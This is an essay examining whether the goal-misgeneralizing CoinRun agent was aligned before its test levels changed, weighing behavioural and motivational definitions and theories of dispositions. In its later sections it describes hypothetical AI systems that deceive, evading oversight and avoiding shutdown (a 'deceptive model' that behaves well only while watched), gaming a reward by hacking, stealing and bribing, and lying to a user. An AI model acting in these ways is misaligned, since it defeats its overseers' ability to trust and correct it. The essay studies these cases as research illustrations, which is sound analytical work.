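# Whether a goal-misgeneralizing AI agent was ever aligned before distribution shift

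## The agent, the shift and the two verdicts

Goal misgeneralization is a machine learning failure in which a trained system keeps its abilities under new conditions but uses them for a goal its designers did not intend, even though the feedback it received in training was correct. AI safety researchers call a system aligned, roughly, when it does or tries to do what the people responsible for it want. Before the conditions changed, the system behaved just as those people wanted. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether it was aligned at that time.

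The best-known example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. Here the agent was a neural network playing CoinRun, a platform game described in OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*. Each level has a single coin at its far end, and the agent must get past fixed and moving obstacles that kill it on contact. It receives a reward only for reaching the coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can practice on a very large number of them.

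Langosco and colleagues trained their agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 such levels. The agent started at the left, and the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10, and the agent became good at it. The researchers then tested the agent on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place, which it had never seen in training. It avoided enemies and obstacles as competently as before, but generally ran past the coin and on to the end of the level.

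It did not miss every coin, since some lay in its path. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often a player that could not see the coin would miss it, and their agent missed it less often, so it may have kept a slight pull toward the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and 1,000 test episodes for each trained agent. Making the coin invisible barely changed the reward, which suggests that their agents picked up coins only by accident. A slight pull would matter to anyone who wanted to name the first agent's goal exactly, but the agents in both experiments were no longer competent at collecting coins. The replication's page of recordings, *coinrun videos*, describes the agent as typically dodging the monsters, reaching the end of the level and earning nothing before time ran out.

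The agent did not change between the two settings. Training was over, and the weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns a picture into a move, stayed fixed throughout the test. The network Langosco and colleagues used also had no memory from one frame to the next, so the same frame would have produced the same tendencies to move left, right or up in either setting. (Shah and colleagues used a network that does carry information forward within an episode, but its weights were also fixed by then.) Shah and colleagues also describe an agent that keeps learning while it cuts down trees, and that goes through a long period of cutting too many. Someone who says that this agent became misaligned may simply be reporting a change in its weights, but the same statement about the CoinRun agent can't be read that way because its weights were fixed.

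The question is whether the finished agent, its weights frozen after the last update, was aligned on levels where the coin is still at the end. It excludes the training period, when the weights kept changing and an early version of the agent could hardly play.

A distribution shift is a change from training in the kinds of inputs a system meets, or in how often it meets them. In CoinRun, the new levels differed from the training levels only in where the coin was placed.

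### Goal misgeneralization and loss of ability

A distribution shift can also simply break an agent. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues show the moved coin alongside a second CoinRun case, in which they changed the picture's contrast and the agent's abilities failed. When Shah and colleagues turned the picture upside down for an agent that had learned to visit colored spheres in a three-dimensional world, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. These agents fail at the intended goal without competently pursuing another one.

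Shah and colleagues include this difference in their definition. In the new setting, the system must still have the abilities that the intended goal requires, and its behavior must fit some other goal but not the intended one. They provisionally count a system as able to do a task if it could be tuned to do it well with little effort compared with learning it from scratch. The CoinRun agent plausibly qualifies, since an agent that can reach the far wall has most of what it needs to reach a coin halfway there. Goal misgeneralization also differs from failure caused by a badly written reward, in which the agent scores well but the designers dislike the result. The CoinRun agent's reward was written correctly, and the agent scored badly on it.

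Researchers can test for the difference instead of judging it from recordings. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports two checks on agents that earn little reward. The first measures how they perform on levels where the intended goal and the suspected substitute coincide. The second measures how well they do at the substitute itself, which was not part of their training. One of the games rewards opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. The suspected failing there is hoarding keys, so the researchers counted the keys the agent carried. The relevant test levels have at most three reachable chests, so any key beyond the third is useless. The results suggested that the agents could still pursue the substitute goal.

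Such a substitute is a proxy goal, a different goal that produces the same or nearly the same behavior in training. In CoinRun the proxy goal is going to the right-hand end. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give an exact version of the idea. Let $U$ score outcomes by the intended goal and $\tilde U$ by the other one, let $S$ be the set of training distributions, and let a policy $\pi$ be a rule for choosing moves. Training is ambiguous between the two goals when

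$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U] \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde U] \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in S.$$

In words, exactly the same policies are best for both goals on every training distribution. This is true, or very nearly true, of getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end while the coin is against the end wall.

Behavior outside training can be surprisingly orderly, which is one reason to say that even a small game-playing network has a "goal", though the word may be too grand. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given shape and color in mazes, then gave each agent 276 different pairs of objects to choose between. They assigned each agent one score per object, and for about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting, these scores correctly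 predicted which object the agent would reach more often. The training reward did not require the agents to have consistent preferences among pairs they had never met.

### Behavioral and motivational definitions

Definitions of alignment are either behavioral, depending only on what a system does or would do, or motivational, depending on what it is trying to do. Hubinger (2020) gives a behavioral definition in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, where an agent is "impact aligned" if it takes no actions that we would judge bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) gives a motivational one, calling an AI aligned with an operator H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do." He means this as a statement about motives, so an assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if the purchase was an attempt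 to please. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano added that a system that is not trying to do what we want is misaligned.

Under a behavioral definition, whether the CoinRun agent was aligned depends on how it behaved in its runs and on which runs count. Under a motivational definition, it depends on what the agent was trying to reach on levels where the coin and the end wall stood side by side. The fact that only the coin was rewarded does not show that the agent was trying to get it. Christiano rejects this kind of inference, because evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness and it would be wrong to conclude that humans are trying to maximize it. He also concedes that his definition is very imprecise, and that alignment becomes hard to talk about at very low levels of ability, for instance when an assistant cannot recognize the person it serves. The CoinRun network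 has no notion of its designers, so the strict wording of his definition hardly applies to it, but we can still ask the looser question of whether it was trying to reach what they wanted it to reach.

Christiano and Hubinger use "intent alignment" differently. Christiano uses it to describe an agent's motivation, as the phrase suggests. Hubinger uses it for a property of the agent's "behavioral objective", which is roughly the goal that a perfect observer with unlimited data would infer from the agent's behavior.

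The phrase "or would do" extends the behavioral definition to dispositions. A disposition is a property that determines what a thing would do under certain conditions, even if those conditions never occur. A glass on a shelf is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Likewise, the finished CoinRun agent was disposed to run past a coin in the middle of a level before anyone had shown it one. This is hard to deny, since the agent's weights were already fixed. The dispute is over whether a disposition that no input has yet triggered bears on the agent's alignment.

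### The places that ordinary usage leaves empty

"The agent is aligned" has the grammar of a complete statement, but it needs at least three more pieces of information before anyone can check it:

$$\text{Aligned}(\text{agent};\ \text{time},\ \text{inputs},\ \text{target}).$$

The target is what the agent should be doing or trying to do, which in CoinRun is getting the coin. People usually specify the target, if only through context, but seldom specify a time or a set of inputs. Christiano's definition names an operator but no time or inputs. Hubinger defines impact alignment in the present tense without qualification, although his definitions of robustness in the same glossary include "deployment/off-distribution". The essay *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* (2021) points out a similar gap in his related term "objective robustness", which should imply that the objective is stable under distribution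 shift, though its definition doesn't mention this. Leaving out the time and inputs does no harm when every choice of them gives the same answer, but for the CoinRun agent the answers differ.

The retrospective verdict is that the agent was misaligned all along. People who reach this verdict consider how the agent would behave in levels beyond those used in training, including levels with a moved coin, whether or not anyone has built them yet. Since the weights never changed, the agent would have behaved the same way in those levels before the test, which only exposed the existing misalignment. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) make a similar point about much more capable systems, warning that they "may appear aligned even when they are not."

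On the time-indexed verdict, the agent was aligned during one period and misaligned during another. On this view, whether it is aligned in a given period depends on how it handles the levels it meets in that period, so it was aligned until somebody moved the coin. A change in the agent's surroundings can therefore make it misaligned even if nothing inside the agent changes.

These two verdicts contradict each other about the period before the shift. The distribution-indexed verdict avoids the contradiction by specifying inputs instead of a time. The agent is aligned relative to levels with the coin at the end and misaligned relative to levels with the coin anywhere, and both statements hold before and after the shift. Friedl and colleagues also define goal misgeneralization relative to distributions. An agent misgeneralizes on certain new distributions if it is optimal for the training objective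 on the training distributions, but on the new ones is optimal for some other objective and does very badly on the training objective. (Real CoinRun agents are good rather than optimal, so they fit this definition only approximately.) Shah and colleagues likewise distinguish training goals from test goals, and observe that on their account "there is no unique revealed objective." The coin and the right-hand end are both training goals of the CoinRun agent, but only the right-hand end is a test goal. The drawback of the distribution-indexed verdict is that "was it aligned?" has no answer until the person asking specifies which levels.

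Published descriptions of the phenomenon use both ways of talking. Langosco and colleagues say that their agent has learned to move right, which implies that it already had the wrong goal during training. Friedl and colleagues say that an agent might pursue a "new goal" off-distribution, which sounds as though it acquired the goal when the distribution shifted. Neither group was trying to settle which description is correct.

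Another answer is that training behavior does not settle whether the agent was aligned. Running to the coin and running to the wall looked the same on every training level, so the record of those runs cannot show which goal the agent had. On a cautious version of this answer, the agent may still have had one goal rather than the other, while on a bolder version there was no fact about which it had.

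These answers judge earlier assurances differently. Suppose a reviewer watches the finished agent on a thousand levels, all with the coin at the end, and signs a statement that it is aligned. The next day, someone moves the coin. On the retrospective verdict, the statement was false when the reviewer signed it, however careful the tests, and the remedy is to test on more unusual levels before signing. On the time-indexed verdict, the statement was true but went out of date, and the reviewer needed a way to notice that the levels had changed. On the distribution-indexed verdict, the statement was incomplete because it was true of the tested levels but false of others, and it was misleading to the extent that readers took it to cover both. If training behavior cannot settle whether the agent was aligned, the reviewer lacked sufficient grounds for the statement, whether or not it was true.

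Which verdict is correct matters little for a video game, but it matters more for an assistant that Shah and colleagues imagine. The assistant learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a woman's social life by booking restaurants, and it keeps booking them once she would prefer to meet her friends by video call. If a company had assured her before the pandemic that the assistant was working toward what she wanted, the verdict would determine whether that assurance was false when the company gave it or only became false later.

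## The case that the agent was misaligned all along

On the retrospective view, the CoinRun agent already had the wrong goal while it was still collecting coins, and moving the coin only revealed it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied much of the vocabulary for this view. It distinguishes what training optimized a system to do from what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. A bottle cap, for example, is designed to keep water in a bottle but doesn't itself optimize for anything.

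### Pseudo-alignment and robust alignment

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings of a network's weights. Sometimes the network it finds is an optimizer too, for instance because it runs its own planning algorithm. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is a proposed opposite of "meta"). The base objective is the score that training used to select the network, and the mesa-objective is the score that the network uses to select its actions. Programmers specify only the base objective, and the mesa-objective is whatever objective training found that produced good performance.

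A mesa-optimizer is robustly aligned if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective across distributions. It is pseudo-aligned if the two agree on past training data but not robustly on the data it may meet later, whether in testing, deployment or further training. The example Hubinger and colleagues give is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door happens to be red. Two objectives fit its training equally well:

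$$O_{\text{base}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if it reached a door}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad O_{\text{alt}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if it reached something red}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The agent is then put in mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. If it reliably goes to the blue doors, it was robustly aligned, and if it reliably goes to the red objects, it was pseudo-aligned. CoinRun has the same structure, with the coin in place of the door and the right-hand end of the level in place of the color red.

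A pseudo-aligned agent is already pseudo-aligned during training, and the shift does not change that, because the definition compares its objective with the base objective on data it has not yet seen. Hubinger and colleagues also hold that a mesa-objective depends entirely on the network's internal workings. Once training is over, the network's output no longer depends on the base objective, so they expect the network to keep pursuing the mesa-objective after a shift.

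All this assumes that there is an inner objective to compare, but Hubinger and colleagues say that a learned algorithm need not have one. They give the example of plants, which mostly carry out heuristics that evolution selected, without trying to achieve anything. A small CoinRun network might likewise have only reflexes for moving right and jumping over things, in which case it is strictly neither robustly aligned nor pseudo-aligned. Hubinger and colleagues also note that internal search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for coherent objectives. Shah and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining goal misgeneralization without requiring any internal representation of a goal. Their definition fits more systems, but it doesn't identify anything inside the agent that was wrong during training.

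The argument also makes a smaller assumption, that the base objective matches what the designers wanted. Pseudo-alignment is a mismatch with the base objective, and Hubinger and colleagues treat any gap between that objective and the designers' intent separately, as the outer alignment problem. The assumption holds in CoinRun, where the agent was rewarded for getting the coin and the designers wanted it to get the coin.

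So the vocabulary lets someone state the retrospective verdict, but whether the verdict is true of a given agent needs an argument.

### The frozen-weights argument

One argument needs no claim about inner search, only the fact that the agent stayed the same.

1. Whether an agent is aligned depends only on what the agent is like inside.
2. The CoinRun agent was the same inside before and after the coin moved.
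3. The agent was misaligned after the coin moved.
4. Therefore, the agent was misaligned before the coin moved.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The sameness premise is safe to assume for the network that Langosco and colleagues trained, which had fixed weights and no memory. It is less safe for an agent with fixed weights that keeps notes or a long record of past conversations, because those are also part of its internal state.

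Still, unchanged weights show only that the same verdict applies before and after the shift. Someone convinced that the agent was aligned in training could use the same argument to conclude that it was still aligned when it ran past the coins. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion, but the unchanged weights don't explain why later failures should outweigh earlier successes. The reason is that alignment is treated as a claim about a range of conditions, so failures in some of them can refute it despite successes in others.

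The premise that alignment depends only on what is inside the agent makes alignment an intrinsic property, like mass and unlike weight, which changes when an astronaut lands on the Moon. Philosophers have argued over whether dispositions are intrinsic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), many have accepted that they are, so that two exact duplicates under the same laws of nature must have the same dispositions. Sydney Shoemaker's counterexample is a key that can open his front door. If somebody replaces the lock, the key loses its disposition to open that door, although the key itself hasn't changed. One reply is that the key only ever had a disposition to open locks of a certain type, which it keeps. Jennifer McKitrick rejects this reply and lists other dispositions that seem to depend on surroundings, including visibility, recognizability and vulnerability.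 The thesis *The metaphysics of dispositions* explains that vulnerability looks like a disposition because a vulnerable thing is susceptible to harm but need not be harmed now. Yet a harbor town can stop being vulnerable to storms because somebody builds a breakwater out at sea. The encyclopedia entry concludes that not all dispositions are intrinsic.

Alignment is not intrinsic to an agent in one respect, because it also depends on the target. If the designers had wanted an agent that runs to the right-hand end, the same weights would have given them an aligned one. The argument is easy to repair by requiring only that agents with both the same insides and the same target are equally aligned. The CoinRun target was the coin throughout, so the repaired argument still applies to the CoinRun agent. It applies less clearly to the social assistant that keeps booking restaurants during the pandemic,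 because what its user wanted had changed, at least on one description.

The harder question is whether alignment also depends on the agent's surroundings, as the key's power to open the front door does. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis considers a disc that would give him a sensation of yellow if he and the disc came together. We could say that the disc is disposed to affect him, that he is disposed to respond to it, or that the two form a system with its own disposition. He thinks the choice doesn't matter in straightforward cases. The frozen agent seems to be a straightforward case, since meeting a moved coin does not alter its weights. What it would do on each level is therefore compatible with attributing alignment either to the agent alone or to the agent and its levels together. If alignment belongs to both together, new levels can end it, just as a new lock ends the key's ability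 to open the door.

There is a practical reason to treat alignment as an intrinsic property of the agent. A company can copy an agent's weights and deploy them in conditions it doesn't control, so a property the weights keep wherever they run is more useful to it than one that holds only in the original setting. This is a good reason to want to know about the intrinsic property, but it doesn't show that "aligned" is the name of that property.

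### Alignment as a disposition

The disposition argument explains why failures on new levels should count against the agent on old ones.

1. A thing can have a disposition that nothing has yet triggered.
2. Before the coin moved, the agent was already disposed to run past coins in the middle of a level.
3. An agent with that disposition is misaligned.
4. Therefore, the agent was misaligned before the coin moved.

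Zare (2026) applies a similar idea to language models in *Functional Emotion Without Character*. Following Aristotle's account of character, she treats alignment as a matter of durable dispositions. On her view, showing that a model is aligned requires both outputs that an evaluator approves of and evidence that the relevant dispositions stay stable under perturbation, distribution shift and changing incentives. This is a claim about evidence, so it bears more directly on whether the reviewer was justified in certifying the agent than on whether the agent was aligned. Her full account of character also requires bodily regulation, continuity over time and a model of oneself. A CoinRun network has none of these, so fragility is a better comparison for it than character.

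The comparison works only if a glass's fragility is more than what the glass would do when struck, and much of the philosophical literature is about cases where the two differ. On the simplest analysis, an object is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if and only if it would respond that way to the stimulus. C. B. Martin described a live electrical wire attached to a device that makes it dead whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire is live now, yet it would not conduct electricity if touched. Philosophers call a disposition "finkish" when the test for it removes it. An engineer could arrange the same thing in CoinRun by loading retrained weights just before any level with a moved coin appears. No tester would ever see the agent run past a coin, but the weights in use before the swap would still have the fault.

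Lewis proposed a repair, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Roughly, an object has the disposition if it has some intrinsic property that, if kept for long enough, would join with the stimulus to cause the response. The CoinRun agent's weights are that property, and it kept them in the actual experiment. The engineer's trick therefore doesn't show that the agent lacked the disposition.

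Sometimes a disposition persists during a test but something, called a "mask", blocks its effect. A glass wrapped in packing material won't break when struck, though most people would still call it fragile. Similarly, if a level builder put a wall directly behind every coin, wherever the coin was, an agent that runs right until it meets a wall would stop at the coin every time. The training levels were much like this, with the end wall next to the coin, so a defender of the retrospective verdict can compare the agent in training to the glass in its packaging.

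Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen reject that description of the packed glass. They hold that the glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, but is disposed to break when struck *without the packing*. Applied to CoinRun, their proposal gives something close to the distribution-indexed verdict, on which the agent is disposed to collect coins that have a wall behind them and disposed to miss many of the others. The comparison with masked dispositions supports the retrospective verdict only if their description of the glass is wrong.

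An agent can also fail without being misaligned. Lewis imagined a person who hates styrofoam and tears apart any styrofoam dish he hears someone strike. The dish breaks when struck even though it isn't fragile. Similarly, an agent that does seek coins would run past them if a prankster reversed its controls at the right moment. A failure therefore reveals a fault in the agent only if nothing else caused the failure. The CoinRun tests meet this condition well because the researchers changed only the coin's position.

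These cases are consistent with the claim that the agent had an untriggered disposition to run past coins, but they make it less clear that this disposition amounted to misalignment. The encyclopedia entry distinguishes dispositions described by stimulus and response, such as the disposition to break when struck, from those named with a single word, such as "fragile". The single word leaves open which stimuli count and how hard the blow must be. "Misaligned" is also a single word, while "disposed to run past coins in the middle of a level" gives both stimulus and response. Inferring misalignment from this disposition therefore requires some account of which stimuli matter.

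Without a limit on which inputs count, the argument proves too much. A heavy enough blow will break a steel bar, but we don't call steel bars fragile. Shah and colleagues found that training on more varied CoinRun levels prevented the goal misgeneralization, but an agent trained that way would presumably still go wrong on some level, perhaps one with a decoy painted to look like a coin. If one failure on any possible input were enough, both agents would be misaligned, and so would every human assistant who might act badly under some drug or threat. A few definitions cover all possible inputs and accept this result, but then the retrospective verdict isn't specific to the CoinRun agent.

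The natural reply is that only relevant or likely conditions count. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman take this approach to dispositions in general. They hold that an object has a disposition if it would give the response in a suitable proportion of the cases in which the stimulus occurs, and that the stimulus and the context in which someone is speaking together fix what is suitable. A version for CoinRun gives every level a weight, with the weights forming a distribution $\mu$, and asks how often the agent $\pi$ would run past the coin:

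$$m(\pi,\mu) \;=\; \Pr_{L\sim\mu}\big[\pi \text{ runs past the coin in level } L\big].$$

The agent counts as misaligned if $m(\pi,\mu)$ exceeds some threshold. Rare failures add little to this score, so the steel bar and the painted decoy are no longer a problem. The score also allows one agent to be more misaligned than another. But whether the CoinRun agent counts as misaligned depends on the choice of $\mu$, because the agent scores close to zero if $\mu$ covers only levels with the coin at the end, and much higher if $\mu$ includes levels with the coin in varied places.

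Using likelihood to decide which situations count creates a problem for the retrospective verdict, because it lets the agent's alignment change over time. Before anyone planned to move the coin, a level with a moved coin was very unlikely, so it would not have counted and the agent would have been aligned. Once the researchers planned their test, such levels became likely, and the agent would have become misaligned without having encountered one. The disposition argument was supposed to rule out such changes.

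The designers' purpose looks like a better choice. They wanted the agent to collect the coin whether or not it was next to a wall, so levels with moved coins were relevant from the beginning. For CoinRun this seems right to most people, and it is probably the best version of the argument. It is harder to apply when the purpose is less simple. A company that trains an assistant to arrange dinners may have had no view about what the assistant should do in a pandemic, so somebody has to decide afterward whether the company's purpose covered that case.

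A third possibility is that the meaning of "aligned" depends on context, as the meaning of "poisonous" does. People who call arsenic poisonous normally mean poisonous to humans, while a vet might mean poisonous to dogs. If "aligned" works this way, a reviewer who calls the agent aligned on levels with the coin at the end and a critic who calls it misaligned across all coin placements could both be right. They would not be disagreeing, but the critic could no longer claim without qualification that the agent was misaligned all along.

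Whoever chooses the conditions must also choose them independently of the result. Critics of analyses that appeal to "standard conditions" object that the phrase can end up meaning "conditions in which fragile things break", which makes it trivially true that a fragile thing would break if struck under standard conditions. Judgments of alignment can become circular in the same way. A company can call every embarrassing input abnormal, and a critic can call any input relevant just because the agent failed on it. Fixing the list of conditions before the test is an obvious safeguard, though someone still has to decide what goes on the list.

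One way to avoid the list is to ask what causes a failure instead of how often failures occur. An agent that chases a painted decoy has mistaken it for a coin, but may still be trying to get a coin. The wall-seeking agent runs past real coins because reaching them was never its aim. By this test, an agent can be aligned despite failing quite often, or misaligned despite succeeding for years. But the test again depends on the agent having a definite aim, and mistakes are not always easy to distinguish from different aims. An agent that chases anything round and yellow could be seeking coins and misidentifying them, or it could be seeking round yellow things.

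### The intended model and the deceptive model

A thought experiment from Shah and colleagues supports looking at an agent's aims. They imagine two very knowledgeable and intelligent AI systems. A1, the intended model, performs its task as the designers wanted. A2, the deceptive model, pursues some undesired goal but knows that if it acts badly, people may shut it down before it achieves that goal. A2 therefore behaves exactly as A1 does during training.

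1. A1 and A2 behave identically throughout training.
2. A2 is misaligned during training.
3. Good behavior in training is therefore not enough to make an agent aligned during training, and its goal matters as well.
4. The CoinRun agent had an unintended goal during training.
5. Therefore, the CoinRun agent was misaligned during training.

It is hard to deny that A2 is misaligned during training, since, as Shah and colleagues describe it, A2 would be plotting to subvert human oversight. Calling it aligned until it acted would be like calling a spy loyal until he copied the files. Hubinger and colleagues classify such a system as deceptively aligned, a form of pseudo-alignment they consider particularly concerning. The system serves the base objective only as a means to its own end.

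A2 is a decisive counterexample to any view that equates being aligned in training with behaving well in training. It is a weaker objection to the idea that alignment is a disposition, since A2 is disposed to act badly whenever it can get away with it. However, A2 is restrained by its own knowledge of the risk of shutdown, rather than by something external like packing material, and philosophers disagree about whether an object's own properties can mask its dispositions. *On Dispositional Masks* reports that Randolph Clarke and Simon Kittle think they can and that Choi thinks they can't. If Choi is right, it may be wrong to say that A2 is disposed to act badly under observation and merely holds back. But it would still be disposed to act badly when unobserved, and that is enough for most people to distrust it.

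The verdict is harder to apply to the CoinRun agent. Shah and colleagues note that a model would have no reason to deceive people unless it "knew" that its actions were not what they intended. So during training, A2 must already distinguish its own goal from the one its designers intend. The CoinRun agent has no concept of its designers and hides nothing from them. If A2 seems misaligned in training mainly because it conceals its goal, then we can't use our reaction to A2 to judge an agent that conceals nothing.

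Another hypothetical in the same paper helps separate the two factors. A company trains an AI system to write software changes, which human programmers accept by clicking a "merge" button. The system ends up with the goal of getting people to click the button. For a long time it writes useful changes, because that is the best way to get clicks. Later, when it better understands the world and its own position, it finds that it can get more clicks by secretly hacking other computers, stealing money and bribing people.

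In the early period, this system makes useful changes and has no secret plan. Many people will still say it was already misaligned, because it made useful changes only to get clicks and would stop once something else worked better. If they are right, a wrong goal is enough to make a system misaligned, even without deceit, so the argument can apply to much simpler systems than A2.

The argument still needs the premise that the CoinRun agent *had* the wrong goal in training. Shah and colleagues stipulate what the system is pursuing in the merge button story, and they do the same for A2. Nobody can stipulate the CoinRun agent's goal, and its training runs fit both goals. The comparison with A1 and A2 shows that the agent was misaligned in training if it had the wrong goal at that point.

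### What the agent was trying to do

Christiano's definition in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, on which an aligned AI is trying to do what its operator wants, fits this conclusion well. On this definition, indifference to the coin is enough to make the CoinRun agent misaligned, even though the agent is nothing like his stereotypical example in the AXRP interview, an AI that wants a great many paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. If the agent was trying to reach the right-hand end of the level all along, the coins it collected in training were a by-product. Its good scores don't make it aligned, because the definition is about motives.

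Whether an agent counts as aligned under this definition, however, depends on how one reads "what H wants". Christiano intends the phrase *de dicto*, meaning that an aligned assistant aims at whatever H wants but may be wrong about what that is. On the *de re* reading, it must aim at the particular thing H in fact wants, whatever its reason for doing so. His well-meaning buyer of apples is therefore aligned only on the *de dicto* reading. Christiano thinks the *de re* reading would also be defensible, but he likes it less because it brings in problems he considers less urgent.

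The assistant that books restaurants gets the opposite results on the two readings. De re, it was trying to do what its user wanted until the pandemic changed her wishes. De dicto, it never was, because its aim was to book restaurants, which only happened to match her wishes. Shah and colleagues illustrate this by supposing that the assistant keeps booking restaurants even when it knows she prefers video calls. In their imagined dialogue, it falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID. On the de dicto reading, which Christiano prefers, this assistant was misaligned from the start.

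For CoinRun the de dicto reading is too demanding. An agent that chased the coin wherever it lay would fail the test along with the agent that runs to the wall, because neither is trying to satisfy its designers. A defender of the retrospective verdict who wants to tell these two agents apart has to use the de re reading, and then has to say what the designers wanted. If they wanted the agent to get the coin, an agent that was trying to reach the wall was misaligned from its first finished run. But we can also describe their wishes one level at a time. On each training level they wanted the agent to go to a particular place, and that place was next to the end wall, where the agent was trying to go. Described this way, its aim matched theirs on every level until someone moved the coin.

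## The case that it was aligned in training and misaligned later

The CoinRun agent went where its designers wanted throughout its training levels, if each level is judged separately. Shah and colleagues define goals similarly, one setting at a time. A system's behavior in a setting is consistent with the goal of performing a task if an observer can view the system as performing that task well there, without further tuning. They took inspiration from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as if it had aims. They call a goal that fits the system's behavior in training a train goal, and one that fits its behavior in the test a test goal.

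### Two goals in training and one in the test

Shah and colleagues tabulate five cases, one of them only a possible example. In each case, both the intended goal and the misgeneralized goal fit the system's behavior in training, but only the misgeneralized goal fits its behavior in testing. In one case, they prompted Gopher, a large language model, with ten sample dialogues about arithmetic. Each sample contained exactly two unknown numbers, and the model had to ask the user for them before it answered. Gopher then correctly handled problems with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it asked needless questions such as "What's 6?" The ten samples fit both the goal of computing the answer with as few questions as possible and the goal of always asking something before answering.

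On this definition, such a system had both the right goal and the wrong one before the shift. We could still describe it as having had the wrong goal all along, since that goal fits its behavior both before and after the shift, but the definition does not rank one train goal above another. When the levels changed, the CoinRun agent lost one of its train goals, the coin, and did not acquire a new one.

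Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization only in terms of an agent's abilities and behavior in the test setting, so the definition can apply whether or not we say the agent was aligned in training. Their abstract is less neutral, since it describes a program that pursues an undesired goal and performs well in training because of it, which sounds like a judgment that the program was never aligned.

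Their flight-booking example shows how far the definition is from a claim about the agent's insides. An assistant learns a traveler's taste from her past bookings. It gives a weight to cost, to the number of stops and to flying at night, and picks the flight with the highest total. She dislikes all three, most of all stops, and her true weights are −1, −5 and −3. The assistant happens to settle on 1, −5 and 2, so it favors expensive night flights. The first set of flights it trained on comes out like this:

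| Flight | Total with her weights | Total with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 7, non-stop, at night | −10 | 9 |
| Cost 4, one stop, at night | −12 | 1 |
| Cost 8, one stop, by day | −13 | 3 |

The assistant picks the non-stop flight with either set of weights, and its choices also match on the other training set. When offered two non-stop flights, one costing 3 by day and one costing 9 at night, it books the expensive one. In this example, anyone can read the mistaken preference in the stored weights. Shah and colleagues nevertheless count the traveler's real preferences among the train goals, because those preferences fit every choice the assistant made in training. Their definition doesn't take the weights into account, so it won't persuade someone who thinks alignment depends on them.

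The case for calling the agent aligned in training is stronger under a behavioral definition. Shah and colleagues describe inner misalignment as a discrepancy between the objective the designers built into training and the objective that best describes what the system does. In CoinRun's training levels, "get the coin" describes what the agent does about as well as any goal could. "Reach the right-hand end" describes it equally well, so whether the agent counts as aligned depends on whether its behavior must fit only the intended goal. That requirement is hard to meet, because almost any finite record of behavior fits more than one goal. Even after the flight assistant has failed, for example, a weight of 0.999 on cost explains its choices as well as a weight of 1. If alignment required a unique fit, hardly any agent would be aligned in any setting.

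### Becoming misaligned without changing

One premise of the frozen-weights argument is that, for a fixed target, alignment depends only on what is inside the agent. Anyone who thinks the CoinRun agent was aligned first and misaligned later has to deny that premise and explain how the agent could become misaligned while its weights stayed the same.

Duncombe's *Relative Change* retells a case of this kind from Plato. At the start of a year Socrates is taller than the young Theaetetus, and by the end he is shorter, because Theaetetus has grown while Socrates has stayed the same height. Peter Geach introduced the term "Cambridge change" for any case in which a description is true of a thing at one time and false of it at another. Some philosophers call a change like Socrates's a "mere" Cambridge change, meaning that it isn't a proper change in him.

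Duncombe presents the difficulty as three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true:

1. No relative change is an intrinsic change.
2. Only intrinsic changes are proper changes.
3. Some relative changes are proper changes.

On this reading, Plato treated relative changes as intrinsic changes of a certain kind, which doesn't help with a network whose weights are fixed. Aristotle held that relative changes are incidental. The Stoics denied that a proper change must be intrinsic. Anyone who wants to count becoming misaligned as a proper change in the agent has to side with the Stoics. In *Cambridge changes revisited*, Weberman defends a modern version of the Stoic position against Geach. His argument depends on things that we identify by properties not reducible to physical ones, such as social phenomena. It might apply to a company's scheduling assistant if we identify the assistant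 by the job it does for people, but it would be harder to apply to a file of weights.

The verdict doesn't need that much metaphysics, though. A woman whose husband dies at sea becomes a widow before any news reaches her. Perhaps that isn't a proper change in her, but she is now a widow and wasn't before, and her pension may depend on it. "Misaligned" could likewise become true of an agent without a proper change in the agent.

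There are good reasons to think that a goal-misgeneralizing agent is sometimes aligned in training and misaligned later. Biologists judge whether an organism suits its habitat, and a habitat can change within the organism's lifetime. Pale peppered moths were hard to see on lichen-covered trees but easy for birds to spot once soot had blackened the bark. Langosco and colleagues produced a similar change in a game of keys and chests, where only opening chests earns reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it was useful to collect every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the same tendency to collect keys no longer suited the maze. The agent routinely wasted time collecting all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

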